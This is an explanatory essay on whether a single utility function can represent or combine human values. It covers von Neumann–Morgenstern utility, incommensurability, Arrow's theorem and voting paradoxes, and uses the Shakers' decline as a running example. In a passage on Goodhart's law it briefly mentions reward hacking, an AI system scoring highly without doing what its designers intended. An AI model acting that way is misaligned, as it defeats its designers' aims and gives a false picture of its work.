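# Can There Be One Universal Utility Function? Combining Individual Values and Judging Them by Long-Run Survival

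## Preferences, utility, fitness and survival

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers or that are better. Economists use these functions to describe what people choose, and some moral philosophers use them, or something close to them, to say what is good. A universal utility function would be a single objective for all agents, or for a society as a whole. Such proposals go back at least to the eighteenth-century utilitarians, and they face two difficulties. The first is that people want different things, and there is no obvious way to add their wants together. The second is that what people want may not keep them, or the groups they belong to, alive.

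The Shakers, a celibate Christian movement, are a clear example of the second difficulty. Their founder, Ann Lee, left England with eight followers in 1774 and settled in upstate New York. Before the American Civil War, the Shakers numbered around five thousand, in ten states. By 1900 there were 855, according to Commonweal, and Deseret News' *The last Shakers* gives a figure of 92 for 1936. One community is left, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. When Sister June Carpenter died there in November 2026, aged 88, two members and a novice remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026).

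These Shakers chose celibacy freely. Arnold Hadd, one of the two, joined at 21 and has stayed since 1978. But a group without births lasts only while it recruits as many people as it loses, and the Shakers stopped doing so. Celibacy was only one cause of their decline. Commonweal also mentions falling conversions, a reluctance to evangelise, and stricter state laws that ended the Shakers' right to adopt. Because they were celibate, the Shakers could not make up for poor recruitment with births.

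Could one utility function serve as the objective for everyone, including both a celibate Shaker and a neighbour with six children? If a way of life dies out, does that count against the preferences of the people who chose it?

### From a ranking to a scale

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the options from least to most wanted, with ties allowed. It must be complete, meaning that given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so someone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A, which leaves them with the option they started with and less money.

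Any finite list of options that a person ranks in this way has an ordinal utility function, a set of numbers in the same order as the ranking. Only the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 500. Averages of ordinal utilities therefore don't show which gamble a person prefers. Suppose one coin flip is between options numbered 2 and 4, and another is between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble then looks better.

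Gambles supply the missing information. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between lotteries:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity.** The comparisons do not run in circles.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of a chance of A and a chance of C is exactly as good as B.
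- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both come bundled with the same chance of the same third thing.

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it without seeming irrational. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. The function u is the expected-utility scale.

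Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u is 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff, the lottery is worth 3/4, and so is Bangkok. The table compares u with two other sets of numbers. In each column, the lottery's entry is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' entries.

| Option | u | 10u + 5 | u² |
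|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 12.5 | 0.5625 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Lottery: 3/4 Cardiff, 1/4 Amsterdam | 0.75 | 12.5 | 0.75 |

The functions u and 10u + 5 represent the same preferences. Both rate Bangkok equal to the lottery, and they agree about every other lottery too, because multiplying every prize's utility by ten and adding five does the same to every average. Squaring u keeps the order of the three cities but rates the lottery above Bangkok, although this traveller is indifferent between them. In general, an expected-utility scale still represents the same preferences only if we multiply it by a positive number, add any number, or do both. Its zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The second column seems to show that Cardiff is three times as good as Amsterdam, but that ratio is meaningless because it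 depends on where the zero is. Ratios of differences are meaningful. In both of the first two columns, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

Much of the trouble with universal utility functions arises because rescaling one person's utilities can change which option has the highest total. Suppose two friends are planning a trip together. One assigns utility 1 to Cardiff and 0 to Amsterdam, and the other does the reverse, so the cities tie when we add the utilities. If we rewrite the first friend's scale as 10u + 5, Cardiff wins 15 to 6, although neither friend's preferences have changed. Before we can add utilities across people, we need something other than their choices to fix the units.

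### What the numbers measure

Nothing so far implies that a high utility number is good for the person who has it, but the word "utility" suggests this because of its history. The philosopher John Broome notes in *Utility* (1991) that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used the word for a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Economists now define utility as the value of a function that represents preferences. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that they also kept using the word for a person's wellbeing, and that philosophers have picked up the habit from them. Both uses still appear in *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept*, a review by Di Foggia, Arrigo and Beccarello (2025), which covers theories of utility as preference and as satisfaction and wellbeing.

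The ambiguity does the most harm on the expected-utility scale. Suppose that wellbeing comes in units, and that a woman reasonably prefers one unit for sure to an even chance of two units or none. Her utility might then be the square root of her wellbeing, which gives the sure unit a utility of 1 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.71. This function describes her choices exactly but is wrong as a measure of her wellbeing, because the first unit adds 1 to her utility and the second adds only 0.41, although we assumed that the two units are equally good for her.

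In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow warned that reading welfare off this scale would let people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income. John Harsanyi, another economist, held that the scale does show how much importance people attach to their goals. Broome answers that Harsanyi was reading a meaning into the word "utility" that its definition does not contain, though he grants that Harsanyi's own work offered a better argument. Arrow is right on the definition alone, but that leaves open whether some further argument can connect the two meanings.

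Hadd's life illustrates the distinction. A function that represents his preferences ranks the life he chose above the ones he turned down, but it doesn't show how good that life has been for him. According to Deseret News, he told a reporter that celibacy had been a "wonderful privilege" and at times a "dreary, horrible existence".

### Three things called universal

The phrase "universal utility function" can mean a function that every agent has (the shared function), a function built by combining the different ones people have (the combined function), or a function that everyone ought to maximise regardless of what they want (the common aim). Each needs a different argument, and refuting one may not refute the others.

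Stigler and Becker (1977) make the best-known case for a shared function in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They hypothesize that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that differences in behaviour come from differences in prices, incomes and skills. For example, somebody who has heard a lot of good music needs less listening time to get the same appreciation, so they consume more of it even though their tastes are the same as before. Stigler and Becker admit that direct proof is impossible and ask readers to judge the assumption by its usefulness. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, applied the framework in a field experiment on risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between people at a given time. Stigler and Becker could attribute these differences, or any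 others, to different histories. But that does little to support a common objective, because two people with the same deep tastes and different pasts still want different things today.

Arrow, Harsanyi and the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm tried a more abstract route. If two people's preferences differ, something makes them differ. Put that something, whatever it is, into the description of the options, and everyone should have the same preferences over the enlarged options. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this is a mistake, and uses a formula to show why. Let a person's utility from comfort c and excitement e depend on age t:

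U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

One formula covers everybody, including a person of 80 who prefers 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement to 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, and a person of 20 who prefers the opposite. Age is a cause of these preferences, and the formula does not show whether anyone would like to be older. So the same function can apply to everyone without there being one ranking that everyone accepts. Broome gives the example of an academic who prefers an academic's life, character included, to a financial adviser's, and an adviser who prefers the opposite. They value different things, and Broome doubts that either is ignorant or irrational.

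People's preferences differ, and the usual tool for combining them is a social welfare function, a rule that turns individuals' preferences or utilities into one ranking for society. The utilitarian version ranks options by the sum of all n people's utilities, u₁ + … + uₙ. Another version ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person alone. For two people whose utilities are measured on a common scale, the sum ranks utilities of 9 and 1 above utilities of 4 and 4, while the worst-off rule ranks 4 and 4 higher. Nearly every proposal includes the Pareto principle, under which society should rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. If all the members of Sabbathday Lake prefer a celibate village to one with families, the principle ranks the celibate village first, regardless of what happens to it later. "Everyone" includes only the people whose preferences go into the rule, which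 leaves out children who will never exist.

The claim that everyone should share a common aim is a moral one. *Modern utilitarianism*, by Broome, defines utilitarianism as the view that each of us should act so that as much good as possible results. This could be true even if nobody wanted it. Philosophers call such a theory agent-neutral. On Derek Parfit's account, reviewed in Hammerton's *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, an agent-neutral rule gives all agents the same aim, while an agent-relative rule gives different agents different aims. Egoism is agent-relative even though it gives everyone the same instruction, because "promote your own welfare" gives each person a different aim. Family duties are also agent-relative, since I must care for my family and you for yours, an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics*. Anyone who thinks such duties are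 basic will reject a common aim, but may still accept a social welfare function as a guide for a finance ministry.

These distinctions show what each of the main disputes is about. Evidence that people's values differ, or that even one person's values don't fit on a single scale, counts against a shared function. Arrow's theorem and the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's both concern combined functions. Arrow proved that no rule can turn individual rankings into a social ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. Future people raise problems for both the combined function and the common aim. The proposal to judge what people want by survival concerns the common aim, though its defenders often rely on a claim about the shared function, that evolution has already given us wants that serve survival.

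### Fitness, and what it is that survives

That last claim relies on an analogy between utility and fitness, which is the expected number of offspring of an individual or a type. In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) compares the utility that rational agents try to maximise with the fitness that natural selection, metaphorically, tries to maximise. He adds that expected offspring is sometimes the wrong measure. When a risk such as a harsh winter strikes all members of a type at once, the variation in their numbers matters as well as the average, and biologists use the long-run growth rate instead.

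Fitness and utility have different scales. Offspring counts have a natural zero and a natural unit, so one can compare the fitness of two animals directly. Utility has neither, so adding five to everyone's utility, unlike adding five to everyone's offspring, changes nothing. Fitness and utility can also rank options differently. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, accepts that they will often agree, because an animal that wants what is biologically good for it tends to leave more young, and the want spreads if it is heritable. But he notes that in a species with culture, a liking for what is popular or entertaining can also spread, even when it is bad for reproduction. Shaker celibacy spread this way, through converts who gave up having children when they joined.

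Population survival is the continued existence of a group over many generations. "Survival" can also refer to an individual, a type or a culture, and one of these can survive when another does not. Carpenter died and the community went on. A type, meaning a genotype or an inherited strategy, can vanish from a thriving population. If cautious foragers outbreed reckless ones, recklessness disappears, but there may be more foragers than ever. Few Shakers remain, but much of their culture survives. The village library holds some 10,000 of their songs, and Chris Moore, a musician who is not a Shaker, started a group to sing them, as described in WFAE's *The Stewards Of A Disappearing Faith* (2016). Carpenter, a trained librarian, did a lot to preserve the culture by spending years cataloguing the village's records so that outsiders could study them, though this could do little to increase the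 number of Shakers.

The end of the Shakers would barely change the size of the human population. But if every human being had adopted their preference for celibacy, there would have been nobody left to convert, and the species would have died out within about a lifetime.

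## Can one person's values be put on a single scale?

Before people with different values can share one utility function, each of them needs a utility function of their own. This requires their preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options, they prefer one or are indifferent between them. Many philosophers think that even thoughtful people who know all the facts don't have complete preferences.

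One source of doubt is value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, such as liberty, equality and mercy, and that none of them reduces to another. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin suggested that conflicts between kinds of liberty may be clashes of incommensurable values, which have no common measure. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the modern debate to this lecture. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can fully represent human values. That conclusion requires incommensurability and not just pluralism, since Broome's formula for comfort and excitement contains two different goods and still gives every mixture of them one number.

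The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. For example, a stranger might offer you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025), Raz thought that nobody can have real companionship without believing that companionship and money are incommensurable. He did not think that companionship is worth more, because people who chose the money would then be acting against reason. But if you turn down every such offer, a utility function can represent your choices by giving companionship the higher number. Raz's example therefore concerns how people think about their options more than how they choose.

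### The small-improvement argument

Another of Raz's examples is a more direct threat to completeness. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and the following three claims all seem true:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with slightly higher pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.

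If the two original careers were equally good, then anything better than the legal career, including the improved legal career, would also be better than the musical one. That contradicts the third claim, so the careers are not equally good. By the first claim, neither is better than the other. Two numbers cannot be related in this way, because one is always larger unless they are equal.

Critics usually attack the first and third claims, arguing that one career may really be better and we don't know enough to see it. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz, finds it hard to believe that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary makes one career better than another. The appeal to ignorance also does little to defend a utility function that represents preferences. In a 1950s version of the argument, the person has no preference between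 the options, and a small improvement to one does not create a preference. Completeness then fails for that person's preferences, even if ignorance is the cause.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, argue on linguistic grounds that all comparatives, including "better", require comparability. If Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's, we readily infer that Kyle's is better, and this inference would be invalid if the papers could be incomparable. We make no such inference with "part of". If my carburettor is not part of your computer, it does not follow that your computer is part of my carburettor. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to a different set of Dorr and colleagues' arguments, which assume that anything good is better than anything that is not good. The inference about the papers might only reflect a habit of taking comparability for granted, though Dorr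 and colleagues consider such explanations and find them unpromising. Even if they are right, we can conclude from grammar only that one of the two careers is at least as good as the other, and to assign the numbers we would also have to know which.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Those who accept that the three usual relations don't straightforwardly apply disagree about why. On Raz's account, which *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) calls the standard one, the claims that law is better, that it is worse, and that the two careers are equal are all false, so the careers are incomparable. In that case not even an ordinal utility function exists, although Rabinowicz notes that a more complex representation, such as a list of numbers for each option, might still be possible.

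Chang thinks that the careers are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her argument uses Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Imagine a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang claims that one small step cannot turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, and critics suspect that it fails in the same way. Even if Chang is right, a utility function could not represent parity, because a number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

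Broome thinks "better" is vague. There are many ways to make the word precise, and each ranks all the options. So the same person has many complete utility functions, and there is no fact about which is the right one. He once used a general principle to argue that vagueness leaves no room for the other two accounts, but in Andersson and Herlitz he accepts a counterexample to the principle and relies mainly on a different case.

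The case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student in wartime France had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student first turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it, so he ends up with a worse option than the one he turned down. Suppose the safe passage is worth 6 and the dangerous one 5, while the value of staying is vague between 4 and 7. If staying is worth 6.5, he was wrong to leave on the second day. If it is worth 4.5, he was wrong to stay on the first day, and if it is worth 5.5, he was wrong both times. No value of staying makes both choices right, so he definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which choice was wrong.

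Chang replies that people may reasonably change direction in life even when they lose something by it, and that an account of hard choices should allow this. Broome partly agrees, since he finds nothing wrong with leaving on the second day if the student has come to regret staying. Chang's other objection is harder to answer. Stipulating that a borderline bald man is bald leaves nothing to settle, but stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design still leaves open how the two compare.

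### Many functions instead of one

A formal fallback avoids having to settle this dispute. It assigns the person a set of utility functions instead of one, and ranks one option above another only if that option has the higher number in every function. Suppose a career's utility is w times its income score plus (1 − w) times its fulfilment score, and any weight w from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable. The table shows the two extremes, w = 0.4 and w = 0.6.

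| Career | Income | Fulfilment | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| Law, slightly better paid | 8.2 | 4 | 5.68 | 6.52 |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 6.40 | 5.60 |

As in Raz's example, the better-paid law career beats the original law career at every acceptable weight, but when either law career is compared with music, neither option wins at every acceptable weight.

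The set also handles a puzzle about risk from the philosopher Caspar Hare. One gamble gives you an improved legal career on heads and an improved musical career on tails. Another gives you the ordinary musical career on heads and the ordinary legal career on tails. Only the first gamble guarantees an improved career, but however the coin lands, its outcome is not better than the other gamble's. Hare thinks we should take the first gamble. The set supports him, because every function in it gives the two improved careers a higher average utility than the two ordinary ones.

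When the functions rank the options differently, the economist Amartya Sen would have a person choose any option that is not worse than any other available option. In the table, that allows music or better-paid law. Broome suggests choosing any option that comes top in at least one function. The two rules can give different results. If one function scores A, B and C at 10, 0 and 4, and another scores them at 0, 10 and 4, Sen's rule allows the compromise C but Broome's does not, because C comes top in neither function.

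Both rules still leave more than one option to choose from. Spizzirri argues that this only postpones the problem, because the final choice needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick, or a fresh human judgement every time. An arbitrary pick seems harmless for a single choice, since both rules exclude any option that every function ranks below another available one. But over a series of choices, someone could swap music for law, and then law for a slightly worse musical career, without breaking either rule. They could avoid this by refusing anything worse than what they have already given up. But then what they may choose depends on their past, which a function that scores only careers doesn't take into account.

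### Writing the function down

Even if a person's values fit on one scale, someone has to write down the utility function before anyone can use it to make decisions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) shows how hard this is for a shopper choosing a product, who cares about sustainability, safety, beauty, price, reliability, bulk and supporting the seller. Even if the shopper limits the list to 24 criteria, they must score every product on each one, including elegance, and decide whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. Adding up the weighted scores may also be a mistake, because the value of one feature can depend on another. Twenty-four criteria form 276 pairs that could interact, and even with only two levels per criterion, there would be nearly 17 million combinations. People also rely on many values that they are unaware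 of and so cannot list.

Heylighen concludes that a complete utility function is impossible because no physical computer could evaluate every combination. That conclusion is too strong, since a formula can assign numbers to infinitely many cases without anyone working through them. But his argument does make it very doubtful that anyone could check that a formula is right in every case.

Acting on an unchecked formula causes trouble. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, without considering that he also wanted to eat. According to Goodhart's law, an indicator becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target. Teachers who aim at test scores drill pupils for the test, and researchers who need more publications publish partial or redundant results. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores highly without doing what its designers intended. But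 we can recognise these outcomes as bad only because we can already compare them with better ones. The examples therefore show that using a wrong function is dangerous, but they don't settle whether a right one exists.

Heylighen prefers the approach of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) point out in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that doctors do something similar when they run many tests and try to move each result into its normal range. When doctors cannot fix everything, they may let blood fats rise to control blood pressure, or put insulin levels ahead of both, depending on the patient's risk of a stroke. A single function of all the test results could in principle produce these trade-offs. The example is therefore a reason not to target any one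 test result, but it doesn't show that patients' overall conditions can't be ranked.

### The case against any single number

Kloumann and Tygert give the doctor example as one of many arguments that an algorithm that deals with people should not have a single number as its sole objective. Some of their other arguments concern disagreement between people, but several apply to one person alone.

Any behaviour maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever happens and 0 to everything else. Kloumann and Tygert reasonably dismiss this function as useless and limit their claim to "optimizable" objectives, which must be simple enough and not defined by their own results. So a complicated function that nobody can write down may still represent a person's values.

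Their evidence from psychology includes a version of Allais's paradox. Given a choice between $1 billion for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 billion, a 10% chance of $2 billion and a 1% chance of nothing, almost everyone takes the certain billion. Given a choice between an 11% chance of $1 billion and a 10% chance of $2 billion, almost everyone takes the second. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion be v₀, v₁ and v₂. If people maximise expected utility, their first choice implies

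v₁ > 0.89v₁ + 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀, and so 0.11v₁ > 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀.

Their second choice implies

0.11v₁ + 0.89v₀ < 0.10v₂ + 0.90v₀, and so 0.11v₁ < 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀.

These contradict each other, so no expected-utility scale fits both choices. But the choices do not form a cycle, so an ordinal function that scores whole gambles can still put them on a single scale.

A cycle of preferences would be more damaging, since it rules out ordinal functions as well. Kloumann and Tygert imagine an applicant who prefers Princeton to Stanford, Stanford to Yale, and Yale to Princeton. This can happen if the applicant has three criteria and prefers whichever university is better on most of them. Suppose the first criterion ranks the universities Princeton, Stanford, Yale; the second Stanford, Yale, Princeton; and the third Yale, Princeton, Stanford. Each university then beats the next one in the cycle by two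 criteria to one. The cycle arises because the applicant counts criteria and ignores how much better one university is on each. Adding up scores would avoid it. Kloumann and Tygert do not show that many people choose by counting criteria.

Kloumann and Tygert's weakest argument comes from statistics. Suppose we want to estimate three or more unrelated averages, and have one noisy measurement of each. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that we can reduce the expected total squared error by using all the measurements to adjust each estimate, whatever the true averages are. For measurements of 2, 1 and 2 with unit variance, their method multiplies each by 8/9. Kloumann and Tygert find it bizarre that unrelated data should help, and blame the use of a single total. But the adjustment can increase the expected error for a particular average even as it reduces the expected total. Someone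 who cares about the total should therefore accept it, while someone who cares about one average in particular should not. The theorem shows that it matters what we add up, but gives no general reason against adding.

### Choosing as if there were one scale

Many economists would reply that none of this matters much, because people who choose consistently behave as if they were maximising one function, however they actually decide. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved this for choices that satisfy the four axioms. Completeness can also seem easy to satisfy, since people do end up choosing something. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, quotes a common textbook definition under which you prefer A to B if you would choose A when you could have either. He adds that the definition needs to be changed to allow for indifference.

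But the theorem applies only if a person's preferences are already consistent. Suppose someone picks music over law today, and next month picks law over a slightly better musical career. No single function fits both choices, yet if the careers are on a par, each choice is reasonable. Even when someone chooses consistently, the function may not explain why. If a person picks law over music by tossing a coin and then sticks with law, their function will give law the higher number only because they chose it.

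The function also doesn't show what is good for the person, as Hadd's life illustrated. Broome prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly to brushing them quickly, but this may be worse for him, since his dentist has hinted that it wears teeth out. Broome still thinks the mathematics is useful, because we can replace "prefers" with "is better for the person than" and keep the same axioms and theorems. He thinks betterness satisfies the axioms fairly well, though not perfectly, and probably better than people's actual preferences do. To show that betterness is complete, however, we would need an argument about the lawyer's and clarinettist's careers themselves, which a record of people's choices can't provide.

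## Why many rankings do not combine into one: Arrow's theorem

Suppose that everyone can rank all the options after all. Combining the rankings is still difficult. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that majority voting can fail with only three voters and three options:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
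| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. All three voters have transitive preferences, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. The applicant who compared Princeton, Stanford and Yale by counting criteria had the same problem, with criteria in place of voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth May used this analogy in 1954 to explain why experimenters had often found cycles in individuals' preferences.

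In a cycle, the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner. If the voters first choose between A and B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins.

With three voters, three options and no ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that this share grows with the number of voters and options if all combinations are equally likely, but that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. But Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, observes that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake and each cares only about their own slice. For example, if three people vote, a split of 60%, 40%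 and 0% loses to one of 0%, 60% and 40%, because the second and third people gain. That split loses to 40%, 0% and 60%, which loses to the first split.

### Arrow's conditions

Condorcet and his successors studied particular voting methods. Arrow instead wrote down what a good method should do and asked whether any method could do it. His question concerned rules that take one ranking from each person, with ties allowed, and use nothing else about how strongly people feel. In their modern form, his conditions are:

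- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings. We may have to choose a rule before we know what people want.
- **Social ordering.** The rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking. Otherwise society's choice can depend on the order in which it compares the options.
- **Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher. Arrow thought that this was beyond debate, except perhaps on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".
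- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Whether society prefers Al Gore to George W. Bush should not depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose strict preferences society always adopts, whatever everyone else prefers.

Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are at least three options and a finite number of people.

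### Why the conditions conflict

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves that any rule that meets the other four conditions must sometimes violate transitivity, as majority voting does. Miku (2022), in *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma*, adapts an older proof from Sen that uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for one option over another if society ranks the first above the second whenever everyone in the group does, regardless of what other people prefer. By the Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive over every pair of options. The proof shrinks this decisive group until one person is left.

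We first show that a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose society ranks A above B whenever everyone in the group does, even if everyone outside it prefers B to A. Let the group's members rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone else put B first, with A and C in any order. Society ranks A above B by assumption, and B above C because everyone does. By transitivity, it ranks A above C. By independence, that result depends only on how people rank A against C, and we let the outsiders rank those two in any way. So the group is decisive for A over C.

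We can replace the first option in a similar way. If the group ranks the options C, A, B and everyone else puts A last, society ranks C above A and A above B, so the group is decisive for C over B. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) builds its proof on these two replacements. Repeating them extends the group's decisiveness from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, B over A, and eventually every other pair.

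Suppose we divide a decisive group of at least two members into two parts. The first part ranks the options A, B, C; the second part ranks them B, C, A; and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. These are Condorcet's three rankings. The whole group prefers B to C, so society ranks B above C. If society also ranks A above C, the first part gets its way against everyone else, because only its members prefer A to C. Otherwise society ranks C at least as high as A, and therefore B above A. The second part then gets its way against everyone else, because only its members prefer B to A.

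Either way, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair, so by the earlier argument it is decisive over every pair. We can keep dividing until the decisive group has one member, who is a dictator.

### Restricting what people may prefer

Since the conditions conflict, we have to give up at least one of them. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting can work if we give up unrestricted domain. Suppose the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a transitive ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

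The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the three bears, who must share a pot of porridge. Papa bear ranks the options hot, warm, cold; Mama bear ranks them cold, warm, hot; and Baby bear ranks them warm, hot, cold. Warm porridge beats each of the others by two votes to one, and hot beats cold, so the majority ranking is the same as Baby bear's.

Condorcet's voters, by contrast, do not have single-peaked preferences on any arrangement of the options (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). When preferences are single-peaked, the middle of three options on a line is never anyone's last choice, but A, B and C each come last for somebody. For the same reason, preferences over the three ways of dividing the cake are not single-peaked either.

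Talking may help people arrange the options along the same line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys of preferences before and after group deliberation fit this idea, though the evidence is still limited. But a universal utility function would have to rank options that differ in many ways, for people who have never met. Their preferences seem unlikely to all be single-peaked along the same line.

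### Accepting gaps or ties in the social ranking

Another response is to let the social ranking be incomplete. Society could rank one option above another only when everyone prefers it. This is like using a set of utility functions to represent one person's hard choices, with people in place of functions. The resulting ranking is transitive, but a single objector can leave two options unranked. If one Shaker prefers a celibate village and one neighbour prefers a village with families, the rule doesn't rank the two villages.

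We could instead keep completeness and require transitivity only for strict preferences, so that ties need not be transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that this merely replaces the dictator with an oligarchy. Society prefers whatever all the oligarchs prefer, and any one of them can veto a strict social preference that goes against their own, so if the oligarchy includes everyone, each person has a veto.

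The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had no reason to expect a society to be consistent in the way that a person is. The objection has some force, but Sen reports a proof that an exactly similar impossibility holds even without any requirement that social choices be internally consistent. One mild consistency requirement is that if society would choose an option from each of two lists, it should also choose that option from the combined list. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) shows that even this requirement significantly constrains voting rules.

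### Overriding unanimity or choosing a dictator

Without the Pareto principle, society could meet Arrow's other conditions with an imposed ranking, which stays the same whatever people want. For example, it could rank ways of life purely by how long they last.

There are better reasons to doubt the Pareto principle in particular cases. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel only because each overestimates his chance of winning. Sen gave an example in which the principle conflicts with personal liberty. Lewd most wants Prude to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then to read it himself, and least wants nobody to read it. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Sen's liberty condition lets each man decide about his own reading, so society should prefer Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, and nobody reading it to Prude reading it. But both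 men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so respecting that shared preference creates a cycle. Critics reply that Sen's condition is a poor account of what a right is. Even if they are wrong, the example supports limiting the Pareto principle, not ignoring everyone's preferences.

Dropping non-dictatorship is simpler. Society can copy one person's ranking, which is complete and transitive. Everyone else's preferences then have no effect, except perhaps to break the dictator's ties.

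### Using the rest of the ranking

Most practical voting methods for three or more options violate independence. The best-known example is the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B's total falls to 9 and A wins, although nobody has changed their ranking of A against B.

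The first voter prefers A, so they have a reason to lie. Borda is said to have answered that he intended his method for honest people. The problem extends well beyond Borda's method. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win, then under every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

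The Borda count can also reject an option that beats every other one in a head-to-head vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a stylised American election with these voters:

| Voters (%) | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | Gore, Bush, Nader, Buchanan |
| 48 | Bush, Buchanan, Gore, Nader |
| 2 | Nader, Gore, Bush, Buchanan |
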